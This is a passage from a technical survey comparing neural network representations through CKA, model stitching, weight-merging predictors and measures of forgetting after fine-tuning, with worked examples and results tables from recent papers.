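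The evidence suggests that networks trained in the same way seldom differ by anything as extreme as a random invertible matrix. It doesn't show that training constrains representations enough for CKA to rank networks by how similar their outputs are. ReSi's networks differed in training only by random seed, and the correlations with output differences were still mostly modest. Ordinary training can also produce outliers of the kind Davari and colleagues describe, as in the networks mentioned earlier where a few images dominated the largest component.

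The reply is weakest for models of unknown origin. Davari and colleagues single out openly released pretrained models, whose training procedure may be unknown or inconsistent. A developer releasing a copy of another model could make it look unrelated to the original by inserting an invertible matrix wherever the architecture allows it, without retraining the model or changing its outputs.

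## Joining the layers of two networks

Two networks can have equal outputs and very different representations, yet the back of one may still be able to use what the front of the other computes. Stitching is a direct test of this. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and two papers developed it into a way of comparing networks: *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* by Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021). For two trained networks A and B, it works as follows:

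1. Choose a layer in each network, usually the same one in both.
2. Keep A up to its chosen layer and B after its chosen layer, and freeze the weights of both parts.
3. Put a small new layer S between them, usually a linear map plus a constant.
4. Fit S and nothing else.
5. Measure the accuracy of the joined network on new inputs and compare it with B's.

The joined network computes

F(x) = back_B(S(front_A(x)))

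In a convolutional network, S applies the same linear map at every position in the image. Bansal and colleagues report the stitching penalty, the joined network's error minus B's. Csiszárik and colleagues report relative accuracy, the joined network's accuracy divided by B's. If B is right on 90% of inputs and the joined network on 87%, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 0.97.

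A linear layer can undo any invertible linear transformation, including the matrix Q that separated the linear networks in the previous section. The rescaled copy of the four-weight network has a CKA of 0.92 with the original, but S can make the stitching penalty zero by dividing the first unit's activation by 10. Stitching can also join networks with different architectures, which averaging the weights of whole models cannot do.

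The new layer has to stay simple, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by joining a front with random weights to a trained back. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the linear layer could not make up for the random front. When they instead trained the whole back of the network, the result could fail to distinguish a trained front from a random one.

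### Two ways to fit the layer

Direct matching fits S to the activations alone. Run the same inputs through both networks, and let X and Y hold the activations of A and B at the chosen layers. Then find the matrix M that minimises

‖XM − Y‖

This is ordinary linear regression, with the solution M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. Fitting M requires no labels, and the back of B is needed only to test the joined network.

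Task-loss matching trains S by gradient descent so that the joined network's final outputs match either the correct labels or B's own outputs. It doesn't penalize activation errors that have no effect on the output, while direct matching penalizes every activation error, including those in directions that the back of B hardly uses.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. They used a plain 10-layer network and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, trained to assign 40 labels to photographs of faces. Joining the halves without a stitching layer gave an average cross-entropy of 7.0 for the plain network and 4.7 for ResNet-20. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and spreading the probability evenly over ten labels would give 2.3. With task-loss matching, accuracy was almost the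 same as B's at most layers of ResNet-20, and 80% of B's at the worst layer. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others. Task-loss matching gave the most stable results when it started from the direct solution, and wider networks stitched better.

### Good stitching with low CKA

Stitching and CKA often gave different answers. Csiszárik and colleagues found that successful stitchings could have different CKA scores, and that CKA did not necessarily indicate how well a joined network would perform. Bansal and colleagues summarise a larger set of comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all with task-loss matching:

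| Difference between the networks | CKA | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Varied, sometimes 0 | Up to 3% more error |
| Training with or without labels | 0.35 to 0.9 | Up to 5% more error |
| A trained on more data | Sometimes 0 | Better than B |
| A wider than B | About 0.7 | Better than B |

The last two rows show an advantage of stitching over CKA. Stitching can show that a front trained on more data improves a weaker network, whereas CKA can only show that the two fronts differ.

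CKA and stitching disagree partly because CKA counts activations that the task doesn't need. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 units of pure noise to a representation. If the original has 100 uncorrelated units, and all units have the same variance, CKA between the old and new versions is √(100/1,100), or about 0.30. A stitching layer can give the noise units a weight of zero, so they don't hurt the stitched network's performance.

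Bansal and colleagues conclude that good networks learn similar representations, and they treat low CKA between networks that stitch well as a flaw in CKA. That conclusion depends on a low stitching penalty being good evidence of similarity, which later experiments call into question.

### Late layers that fit early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported the first warning sign in *Model Stitching*, where they connected a late layer of one small ResNet to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suggested that the stitching layer was finding different activations that happened to give similar results, rather than reproducing the second network's usual ones.

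Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested that idea on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They also stitched networks to themselves. In one ResNet-18, they fed the output of the last block (the eighth) back in after the first, so the image went through blocks 2 to 8 twice. Relative accuracy with task-loss matching was 1.00. It was 0.40 when they instead skipped from the first block to the end.

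They then checked how often each score identified the right layer. Within a single network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks with different seeds, each layer should be most similar to the one at the same depth. Guessing the matching layer in the second network would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
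|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

("Accuracy" is that of the joined network, and "distance" is the error left after the regression.)

Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This may be less serious than it sounds, because many of the relative accuracies were close to 1.00, so tiny differences could decide the order. But a score that is nearly 1 for both neighbouring and distant layers is of little use for comparing them.

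### Activations the network never produces

The likely cause is that training can reach a low loss with activations unlike any that B produces. Suppose the back of B turns a number u into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) for the correct label, and B's own front never produces a u above 3. At u = 3 the loss is 0.05, and at u = 30 it is nearly zero. Task-loss matching therefore pushes u toward values like 30, which direct matching would penalize because they are far from B's own.

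Balogh and Jelasity looked for such activations by training a separate detector for each layer to distinguish B's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They then scored how well the detector separated stitched activations from real ones, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. The score was 1.00 when they fed the last block's output back in after the first block, even though relative accuracy was also 1.00. Most other combinations of distant layers also scored near 1. Connecting the first block to itself gave 0.55, but connecting the sixth block to itself gave 0.89, even though the connecting layer left activations unchanged at the start of training.

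With direct matching, whenever the joined network was accurate, its activations also looked normal to the detector.

Balogh and Jelasity also ran tests like those of Ding and colleagues, using the accuracy of linear probes on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. One test deleted components from a layer, and the other varied the layer and the random seed. These are averages of their Spearman correlations over the three datasets and two architectures, counting results that were not significant as zero:

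| Score | Deleted components | Layer and seed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Direct matching, distance | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| CKA | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| PWCCA | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Procrustes | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Only the accuracy of direct matching did well on both. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it is an accuracy and the tests measure differences in accuracy. Depth alone could also explain much of the second column, as in the original benchmark. The tests did not include task-loss matching, so they don't show how much worse it would have done.

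Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise. It fits the stitching layer to activations, which keeps the inputs to B realistic, and then evaluates the result by behaviour. Direct matching can fail when the two networks differ only in ways that don't affect the output. This may have happened at some of the layers where Csiszárik and colleagues got good results from task-loss matching. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are incompatible, although a failure could also mean that training did not find a good stitching layer.

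### Colour, digits and random noise

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built networks that rely on different features and showed that task-loss matching could not distinguish them. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one dataset, the colour always matched the digit, so a network could use either to predict the label. They trained some ResNet-18s on images where only the digit predicted the label, and others on images where only the colour did, to control which feature each network used. All of these networks were over 98% accurate on images where colour and digit matched.

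They then joined the front of a colour network to the back of a digit network, training and testing the stitching layer on images where the colour matched the digit. At all five layers they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. The same happened when the front came from a network trained only on plain coloured squares.

Some information about the digits might still have passed through the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on plain coloured squares, which contained no digits. The later layers came from a network trained on black-and-white digits, which was 99.0% accurate on its own task. The joined network named the colours with 100% accuracy, whichever layer it was joined at.

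They went further with ResNet-50s and larger datasets:

| Front | Back | Accuracy, early to late layers | Back network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of ImageNet photographs | Ten kinds of birdsong | 15% to 88% | 78% |
| Random noise in 1,000 clusters | ImageNet | 5% to 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet with altered textures | ImageNet | 11% to 49% | 76% |

In the noise experiment, Smith and colleagues fed the stitching layer examples scattered around one random point for each class, in place of activations from a front network. Accuracy was above 96% from the third block onwards. In another test, they joined a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching layer learned the shift, especially at later layers.

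Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the activations form well-separated clusters. Simple algebra supports this for the last hidden layer. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points that B classifies as "0", "1" and so on, regardless of what the clusters mean. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely, which made the clusters harder to separate.

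People usually stitch networks that share a task, so the experiments with new tasks depart from normal practice. The result for the colour and digit networks does not have this limitation, and it is the clearest evidence that a low penalty does not show that two networks rely on the same features. Testing on images with mismatched colours and digits would have exposed the difference, but only someone who already suspected the shortcut would think to do that. In ReSi's shortcut test, CKA separated image classifiers that relied on coloured dots to different degrees, but the dots in those test images were randomly coloured.

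### Images that look the same to the front network

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, look for such differences without knowing the shortcut in advance. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front of A produces almost the same activations as for the real image. The new image keeps whatever A uses and can lack the rest. They then fit the stitching layer on these images so that the joined network's response to them matches B's.

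If B uses the same features as A, it responds to a generated image much as it would to the original. But if A relies on colour and B on shape, the generated image may contain no recognisable shape, and the stitching layer learns to reproduce a meaningless response from B. The joined network then does badly on ordinary images. The method needs B's own outputs or activations as the target. With the correct labels as the target, the generated images make little difference, because A's front produces nearly the same activations for them as for the originals, and B's response to them isn't used.

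Athanasiadis and colleagues score the result by agreement with B, not by accuracy. For one input, with g and h the probabilities from B and from the joined network,

agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

For g = (0.9, 0.1) and h = (0.5, 0.5), this ratio is 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as B and joined it to the fronts of four networks: B itself, one trained with another seed, one trained mostly without labels, and one trained on images in which a few coloured pixels indicated the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at deep layers for all four, even when the target was B's outputs or activations. With the generated images, agreement fell more sharply from each front to the next, and for the network trained on coloured pixels it quickly dropped to chance.

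In another test, they added telltale pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitching learned to use them, while stitching on generated images mostly did not. The results broadly held for other architectures. With one choice of target, however, the method failed a basic check on a large vision transformer because it could not properly join the network to itself.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared their stitching scores with CKA, on both ordinary and generated images. They used a version of stitching that matches B's activations at the join and at the layers after it. Both scores showed differences on generated images that didn't appear on ordinary ones, but the two scores could still differ considerably from each other. They plot these results across the layers and give no correlation, so the comparison doesn't show which score better tracks the outputs of separate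 networks. They also acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to judge the scores against.

The generated images make the test stricter than a comparison of outputs on photographs, because two networks could agree on every photograph they receive and still respond differently to images generated from noise. A low score is a reason to suspect that the networks use different features, but it doesn't prove that their outputs on photographs differ.

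### When similar representations are enough

Almudévar and Ortega provide a theory that connects stitching with representational similarity. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations of input X in two networks, and Y the correct label. They write I(U; V | W) for the conditional mutual information, which is how much U reveals about V to someone who already knows W. They define the two kinds of similarity as

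functional: I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

representational: I(Z₂; X | Z₁) = I(Z₁; X | Z₂) = 0

Two representations are functionally similar if neither adds information about the label to what the other contains, and representationally similar if neither adds information about the input. If the input determines the label, a representation that adds nothing about the input can't add anything about the label, so representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. It isn't necessary, because two representations might both record the animal in a photograph, which is the label, while only one records the background.

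These definitions place no limit on how hard the information is to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore turn to usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can use. Let the family contain the back of the second network, either alone or after any permitted stitching layer. The usable information about the label that Z₂ has and Z₁ lacks is then

max(0, lowest loss of the joined network − loss of the second network)

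where the loss is cross-entropy. This is the stitching penalty, measured in cross-entropy and set to zero if the joined network does better. Training a stitching layer on the task loss estimates it.

If a permitted layer s turns Z₁ exactly into Z₂, the back of the second network receives its usual activations and gives its usual outputs. The formal version of this sufficiency result assumes that representations are deterministic functions of the input and that composing two permitted layers gives another permitted layer. It covers only exact matches. For approximate matches, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment scores, which include CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

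Almudévar and Ortega also claim a converse, that if perfect stitching is possible in both directions, the two representations contain the same information about the label. They assume that each back makes the best possible predictions from its own representation and that the stitching layer can approximate any function. But their proof shows only that the representations leave equal *amounts* of uncertainty about the label, which doesn't establish that they contain the same information about it.

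Suppose there are 1,000 images, half of cats and half of dogs, and each representation is a single bit that is right for 90% of each class. If the two bits are wrong on different images, they disagree on 200 images. Passing either bit unchanged to the other network's back gives the same loss, so stitching is perfect in both directions. Yet one bit alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, and both together leave 0.20, so each adds information to the other. The formula for usable information still holds, because no predictor in its family takes both representations as input. A penalty of zero therefore means that the losses are equal, but the representations can still be wrong on different images.

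This gap does not affect the sufficiency result, which fits the comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers described earlier. Other predictions of the theory also held. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two scores. On CIFAR-100, similarity was almost always at least as high for the 20 broad categories as for the 100 detailed ones, as expected if a layer that preserves the detailed labels also preserves the broad ones.

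CKA closely tracked how well a rotation and a change of scale could turn one representation into the other, with an R² of 0.937 in networks without convolutions. This supports CKA as a measure of representational similarity, but neither measure compares the networks' outputs. All the networks were image classifiers, and none were transformers.

The sufficiency result also does not cover the first network's own outputs, which can differ from the second's even if the representations are identical, as in the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" outputs.

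A milder version of this occurs in practice. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations designed to cause errors. On ImageNet, more resistant networks had more similar representations in the last hidden layer, according to CKA, Procrustes distance and two other measures, but their predictions for ordinary images matched less often. More resistant networks are usually less accurate on such images, which allows their predictions to differ more. The researchers traced the differing predictions to the final classification layer, and retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike.

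## Predicting whether two fine-tuned models can be averaged

Merging combines the weights of two networks into a single network of the original size, whereas stitching adds a new layer between parts of two networks. People mostly merge models fine-tuned from the same base. For example, merging one copy of an image model trained to read traffic signs with another trained to recognise flowers should give a model that can do both. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) notes that merging requires no further training or access to the original training data.

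Let θ₀ be the weights of the base, and θ_A and θ_B those of the two fine-tuned models. The task vector of a model is the change that fine-tuning made, so τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ and τ_B = θ_B − θ₀. The simplest merges add a share c of both changes to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + c·(τ_A + τ_B)

With c = ½ this is the plain average of the two models. The Euclidean distance between the task vectors equals the distance between the models' weights, because the base cancels out. But the cosine between the weights of two fine-tuned models is usually close to 1 because both contain the base, so researchers compute it on the task vectors instead.

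Fine-tuning rarely reorders hidden units, so weight measures are more likely to work here than with separately trained networks. A good measure would also save work, since 20 models make 190 pairs, each of which would otherwise have to be merged and tested.

### Scoring a merge

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, score a merged model by the share of each original's accuracy that it keeps, averaged over the two tasks:

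score = ½ · (merged accuracy on A / accuracy of model A on A + merged accuracy on B / accuracy of model B on B)

If the original models reach 90% and 80% accuracy on their own tasks and the merged model reaches 81% and 76% on the same tasks, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.95, and the score is their average, 0.925.

A high score does not always mean that a merged model kept the skill learned in fine-tuning, because a model may do fairly well on a task without being trained for it. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) account for this by merging a language model trained for a task with one trained for something else, and measuring how much of the gap between their scores the merged model closes. On tasks that require using retrieved documents and tools, the specialists averaged 0.41, while the other models and the models merged by plain averaging both averaged 0.21. The merged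 models therefore closed none of the gap, although by the first formula they kept about half of the specialists' performance.

### Twenty-eight measures on 190 pairs

Zhou and colleagues used two sizes of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, called ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned each on 20 image-classification tasks, including handwritten digits, satellite photographs and traffic signs, and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. These are the average scores for ViT-B/16:

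| Method | How it combines the task vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Adds 0.5 of each | 95.9% |
| Task arithmetic | Adds 0.3 of each | 91.0% |
| DARE | Sets a random 90% of entries to zero, multiplies the rest by 10, then averages | 95.6% |
| TIES | Keeps the largest 20% of entries, resolves conflicts of sign, and adds 0.3 of the result | 84.2% |
| TSV | Keeps the main directions of each layer's change and makes the two models' directions orthogonal | 98.2% |

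The researchers computed 28 measures for each pair of models before merging them. Eighteen use only the weights: five compare the task vectors directly, seven measure how close the two vectors are to lying along a single line, and six compare the main or weakest directions of change within layers. Four compare the models' average activations in the last layer, on ten images from each task. The other six compare gradients of the loss with respect to either the weights or the image's pixels.

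These are the Pearson correlations of some single measures with the score for ViT-B/16:

| Measure | Weight averaging | Task arithmetic | DARE | TIES | TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-vector cosine | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Ratio of task-vector lengths | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Overlap of least-changed input directions | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
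| Activation cosine | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Activation dot product | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Distance between weight gradients | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Distance between pixel gradients | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

The cosine between task vectors is almost useless as a predictor. Euclidean distance at least correlates with the scores in the expected direction, but its best correlation, −0.21, accounts for only about 4% of their variation. The activation dot product predicts the scores much better for three of the methods but fails for the other two.

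### Near models that merge badly

A loss surface with two weights, x and y, shows why distance can mislead:

L(x, y) = (x² − 1)²

The loss is zero along two parallel valleys, x = 1 and x = −1, for every value of y. The models P = (1, 0), Q = (−1, 0) and R = (1, 10) therefore all have zero loss. P and Q are only 2 apart, but their average, (0, 0), lies on the ridge between the valleys and has a loss of 1. P and R are 10 apart, but their average, (1, 5), lies in the same valley and has a loss of 0.

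Models trained for different tasks have different loss surfaces, but the same reasoning applies. Let Δ = θ_B − θ_A. The plain average is a step of Δ/2 away from model A, so for small Δ its loss on task A is approximately

L_A(θ_A) + ½·g_AᵀΔ + ⅛·ΔᵀH_AΔ

where g_A is the gradient and H_A the Hessian of task A's loss at θ_A. Euclidean distance gives the length of Δ and nothing about g_A or H_A. Two models can therefore be far apart and merge well if they differ only in weights that matter little to either task.

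Separately trained networks usually lie in different valleys, as P and Q do. Schürholt averaged networks that had learned the same task from different random seeds, so conflicting tasks cannot explain a failure. Averaging two or more always gave lower accuracy than the individual networks had. Aligning their hidden units first reduced the drop but never eliminated it, and randomly reordering the units of five networks made the result worse. Accuracy generally fell further as he averaged more networks, and it was lower for larger networks and harder tasks.

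Part of the decline with more networks probably comes from shrinkage. The average of n mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√n times as long as each one, or 0.45 times for five networks. Averaging fine-tuned models shrinks only their task vectors in this way, because it leaves their shared base unchanged.

Schürholt also estimated how each weight was distributed across the networks and sampled new networks from those distributions. The sampled networks did better than averaged ones on MNIST and SVHN, but no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

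### Combining the measures

Since no single measure worked for every method, Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 28, choosing the coefficients that gave the highest correlation with the score. To test it, they set aside all 19 pairs that involved one task, fitted the coefficients on the other 171 pairs, and computed the correlation on the 19. They repeated this for each task and averaged the results:

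| Method | Best single measure, ViT-B/16 | Weighted sum, ViT-B/16 | Weighted sum, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| DARE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| TIES | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| TSV | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

(The single-measure correlations cover all 190 pairs at once, so the columns are only roughly comparable.)

A correlation of 0.6 is high enough to help choose which pairs to try first, but it leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. The test is also easier than it sounds, because only one model in each of the 19 pairs is new. The other appeared in the fitting, so a predictor could do well by learning which familiar models merge well with almost anything. A useful baseline would be to rank the pairs by the familiar model's average score with other partners.

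Zhou and colleagues removed one group of measures at a time and refitted the sum. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32, far more than removing any other group. Removing the five direct comparisons of task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01, although the drop was 0.08 for TIES on ViT-B/16. Removing the activation measures made almost no difference for ViT-B/16, even though they were the best single predictors for three methods, presumably because other measures in the sum carry much of the same information.

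These refitted results are better evidence than the coefficients. The fitting penalizes large coefficients, which is meant to keep only the useful measures. But correlation does not depend on scale, so shrinking all the coefficients together reduces the penalty without changing the correlation. The fitting can therefore keep shrinking them indefinitely, and their final values depend on when it stops.

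The size of two models' gradients seems to be a better signal of a successful merge than their alignment, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment is the most basic signal. In their single-measure results, the cosine between the gradients, which measures alignment, has correlations between −0.04 and 0.09, while the distance between them reaches −0.32. Distance also grows when either gradient is large, whichever way the two point. Consistent with this, penalising large gradients during fine-tuning in a follow-up experiment raised the average score from 93.0% to 93.4%, with gains for every method except TIES.

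### How the method changes the answer

Zhou and colleagues identified the five measures with the largest coefficients for each merging method. On average, two methods shared 64% of their top five. Weight averaging, DARE and TSV formed one group with the same top five, and task arithmetic and TIES formed another, but methods from different groups shared only two measures. The coefficients for TSV and TIES had the same sign for 57% of the measures, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

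DARE's random deletions and rescaling cancel out on average, so its expected result is the plain average. This helps explain why the same measures predict both. Weight averaging adds 0.5 times the sum of the task vectors to the base model, and task arithmetic differs only in using 0.3 instead. That difference alone reduces the correlation for the activation dot product from 0.45 to 0.09.

When task vectors are scaled by 0.3, a merged model may fail because it has too little of each vector, even if the two don't conflict. TIES also scales by 0.3, after discarding most of the entries. The low scores of both TIES and task arithmetic may therefore largely reflect how much fine-tuning each task needs, which comparing the two models would not reveal.

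In language models, weight distance helps to choose between merging methods. Bolton and colleagues trained a small network to pick one of three methods using measures that included weight cosine, Euclidean distance, KL divergence and activation similarity. The models were 7-billion-weight versions of Cohere's Command A. The selector's choices closed 65% of the gap to the specialist on average, compared with 42% for always using plain averaging, the best fixed choice. The same selector also beat every fixed method on models with 111 billion weights.

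Plain averaging was more likely to be the best of the three methods when the two models were further apart in Euclidean distance, and TIES was less likely to be. This only ranks the methods against each other, so distant models may still merge poorly with all three. The selector used all its measures together, so its success doesn't show how much the weight measures contributed.

### Hidden states in language models

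In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on eight language tasks and merged all 28 pairs of the resulting models with five methods. None of the four weight measures they tested, including task-vector cosine, correlated significantly with the accuracy lost in merging. The distance between the models' last-layer activations correlated significantly with that loss for every method except DARE.

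The paper reports p-values instead of correlations. With 28 pairs, the p-values for activation distance, except for DARE, correspond to absolute correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, and those for cosine to about 0.1 to 0.2. A sample this small could easily miss a real correlation of 0.3, so the result does not rule out a modest role for the weights.

The 28 pairs also come from only eight models, and one of them, trained on the WNLI pronoun puzzles, had activations far from most of the others. If that model alone produced the correlation, the Mantel test would give a p-value of about one in eight. But the pattern recurred when Cao and colleagues merged all eight models at once, and again in three groups of eight models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. In every group, the models that lost most of their accuracy had unusually distant activations. Activation distance is therefore a convincing way to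 spot a model that will merge badly, but there is less evidence that it can rank ordinary pairs. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking activations before conflicts between weights.

Cao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If two models' activations are a distance D apart, the merged model's activations must be at least D/2 from those of one of them, however the models are merged. But different activations need not mean lower accuracy, as the stretched representations in earlier sections showed. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models has a low loss, which would mean that averaging them already works.

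### One model or the pair

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, argue that how well a model merges depends on the model itself rather than on the pair. They fine-tuned 824 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each to correct one factual error, and kept the 639 that then gave the right answer. They repeatedly merged each copy's weight changes with those of 50 randomly chosen others and scored the copy by the share of merges in which its correction survived. The size of the weight change had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 with this score. How close the base model had already been to the right answer predicted the score better. Corrections that had survived every merge did about equally well with partners that merged well and partners that merged badly.

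Zhou and colleagues dispute this view because, in their results, the useful measures vary with the merging method and the partner. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Averaging over random groups of 50 partners hides most of the effect of any one partner, and corrections that survive every merge are the least likely to depend on which models are merged. In addition, one model can dominate some of the pairwise measures that Zhou and colleagues compute. For example, a model with large gradients is far from all its partners by gradient distance.

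## Fine-tuned models and what they forget

Fine-tuning can damage a model even if nobody merges it with another. A language model trained further on chemistry questions may get better at chemistry but worse at following instructions or writing code. Researchers call this loss forgetting. Retesting the model on old tasks reveals some of the damage, but no set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model can do. It would therefore help to have a measure that predicts how much a fine-tuned model has forgotten by comparing it with its base model.

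In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared nine such measures to find out why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. In RL, it generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well.

### Even and odd digits

They compared the measures on a small network, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, because they needed thousands of fine-tuned models. The network first learned two tasks, from 500 images each. One was to classify pictures of clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset. The other was to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as a handwritten digit, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Each training label was chosen at random from the correct digits, so a well-trained network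 would spread its probability over all five.

Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. They used five methods:

- SFT with the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit
- SFT with a random choice of 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits
- SFT with "oracle" labels, chosen to be always correct while staying as close as possible to the original network's probabilities
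- RL with a reward for the right parity
- RL with the same reward and a penalty on KL divergence from the original network

They varied the learning rate and the length of training, which gave about 500 networks per method, including copies saved during training. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

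| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs | L2 (Euclidean) distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights | L1 distance (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights | Spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Activations | L1 distance | 0.52 |
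| Activations | L2 distance | 0.55 |

Forward KL is KL(original‖fine-tuned), and reverse KL swaps the two. All the output measures used digit images, so the best predictor of damage to the old task needed no data from that task. The table does not include plain Euclidean distance between the weights.

Forgetting and all nine measures tend to grow during training, which should raise every measure's correlation with forgetting. A harder test is whether different training methods fall on the same curve when forgetting is plotted against a measure. They did for forward KL, and the curves for the two arbitrary SFT labellings also coincided. For activations, each method had its own curve, so the same amount of change went with different amounts of forgetting. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused forgetting.

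### The choice of output measure

L2 distance between the outputs predicted forgetting no better than the weight and activation measures did, so comparing outputs is not enough by itself. Part of the reason may be that some output measures hardly respond once a network strongly prefers one answer. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.2 for an image of a 4, and fine-tuning makes it prefer "0":

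| Probability of "0" | Probability of each other even digit | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.996 | 0.001 | 3.92 | 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both networks always give a correct answer. Between the two rows, forward KL nearly doubles because it heavily penalises low probabilities for answers the original network often gave. Reverse KL rises by 14%, and the other two rise by about 5%. If forgetting continues as the network suppresses its old answers further, forward KL can keep rising with it, but the bounded measures can't. This doesn't explain why total variation did so much better than L2, though L2 also gives more weight to one large change than to several small ones with the same total.

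### Why a local measure can miss forgetting

Fisher-weighted distance did worse than might be expected, given that it approximates KL for small weight changes. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from images of clothes, so this measure included information about the old task that forward KL lacked. The full matrix is very large even for this network, so they presumably used an approximation such as its diagonal, which likely hurt the result. The weight changes may also have been too large for any local approximation to be accurate.

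Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show how much the size of the change can matter. They fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and tracked each model's margin on 64 facts, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest alternative. They made small changes to the weights in eight directions, measured the effect on each margin, and used the results to predict the effects of other small changes. At the main learning rate, the predictions correlated with the true effects at 0.974 to 0.998.

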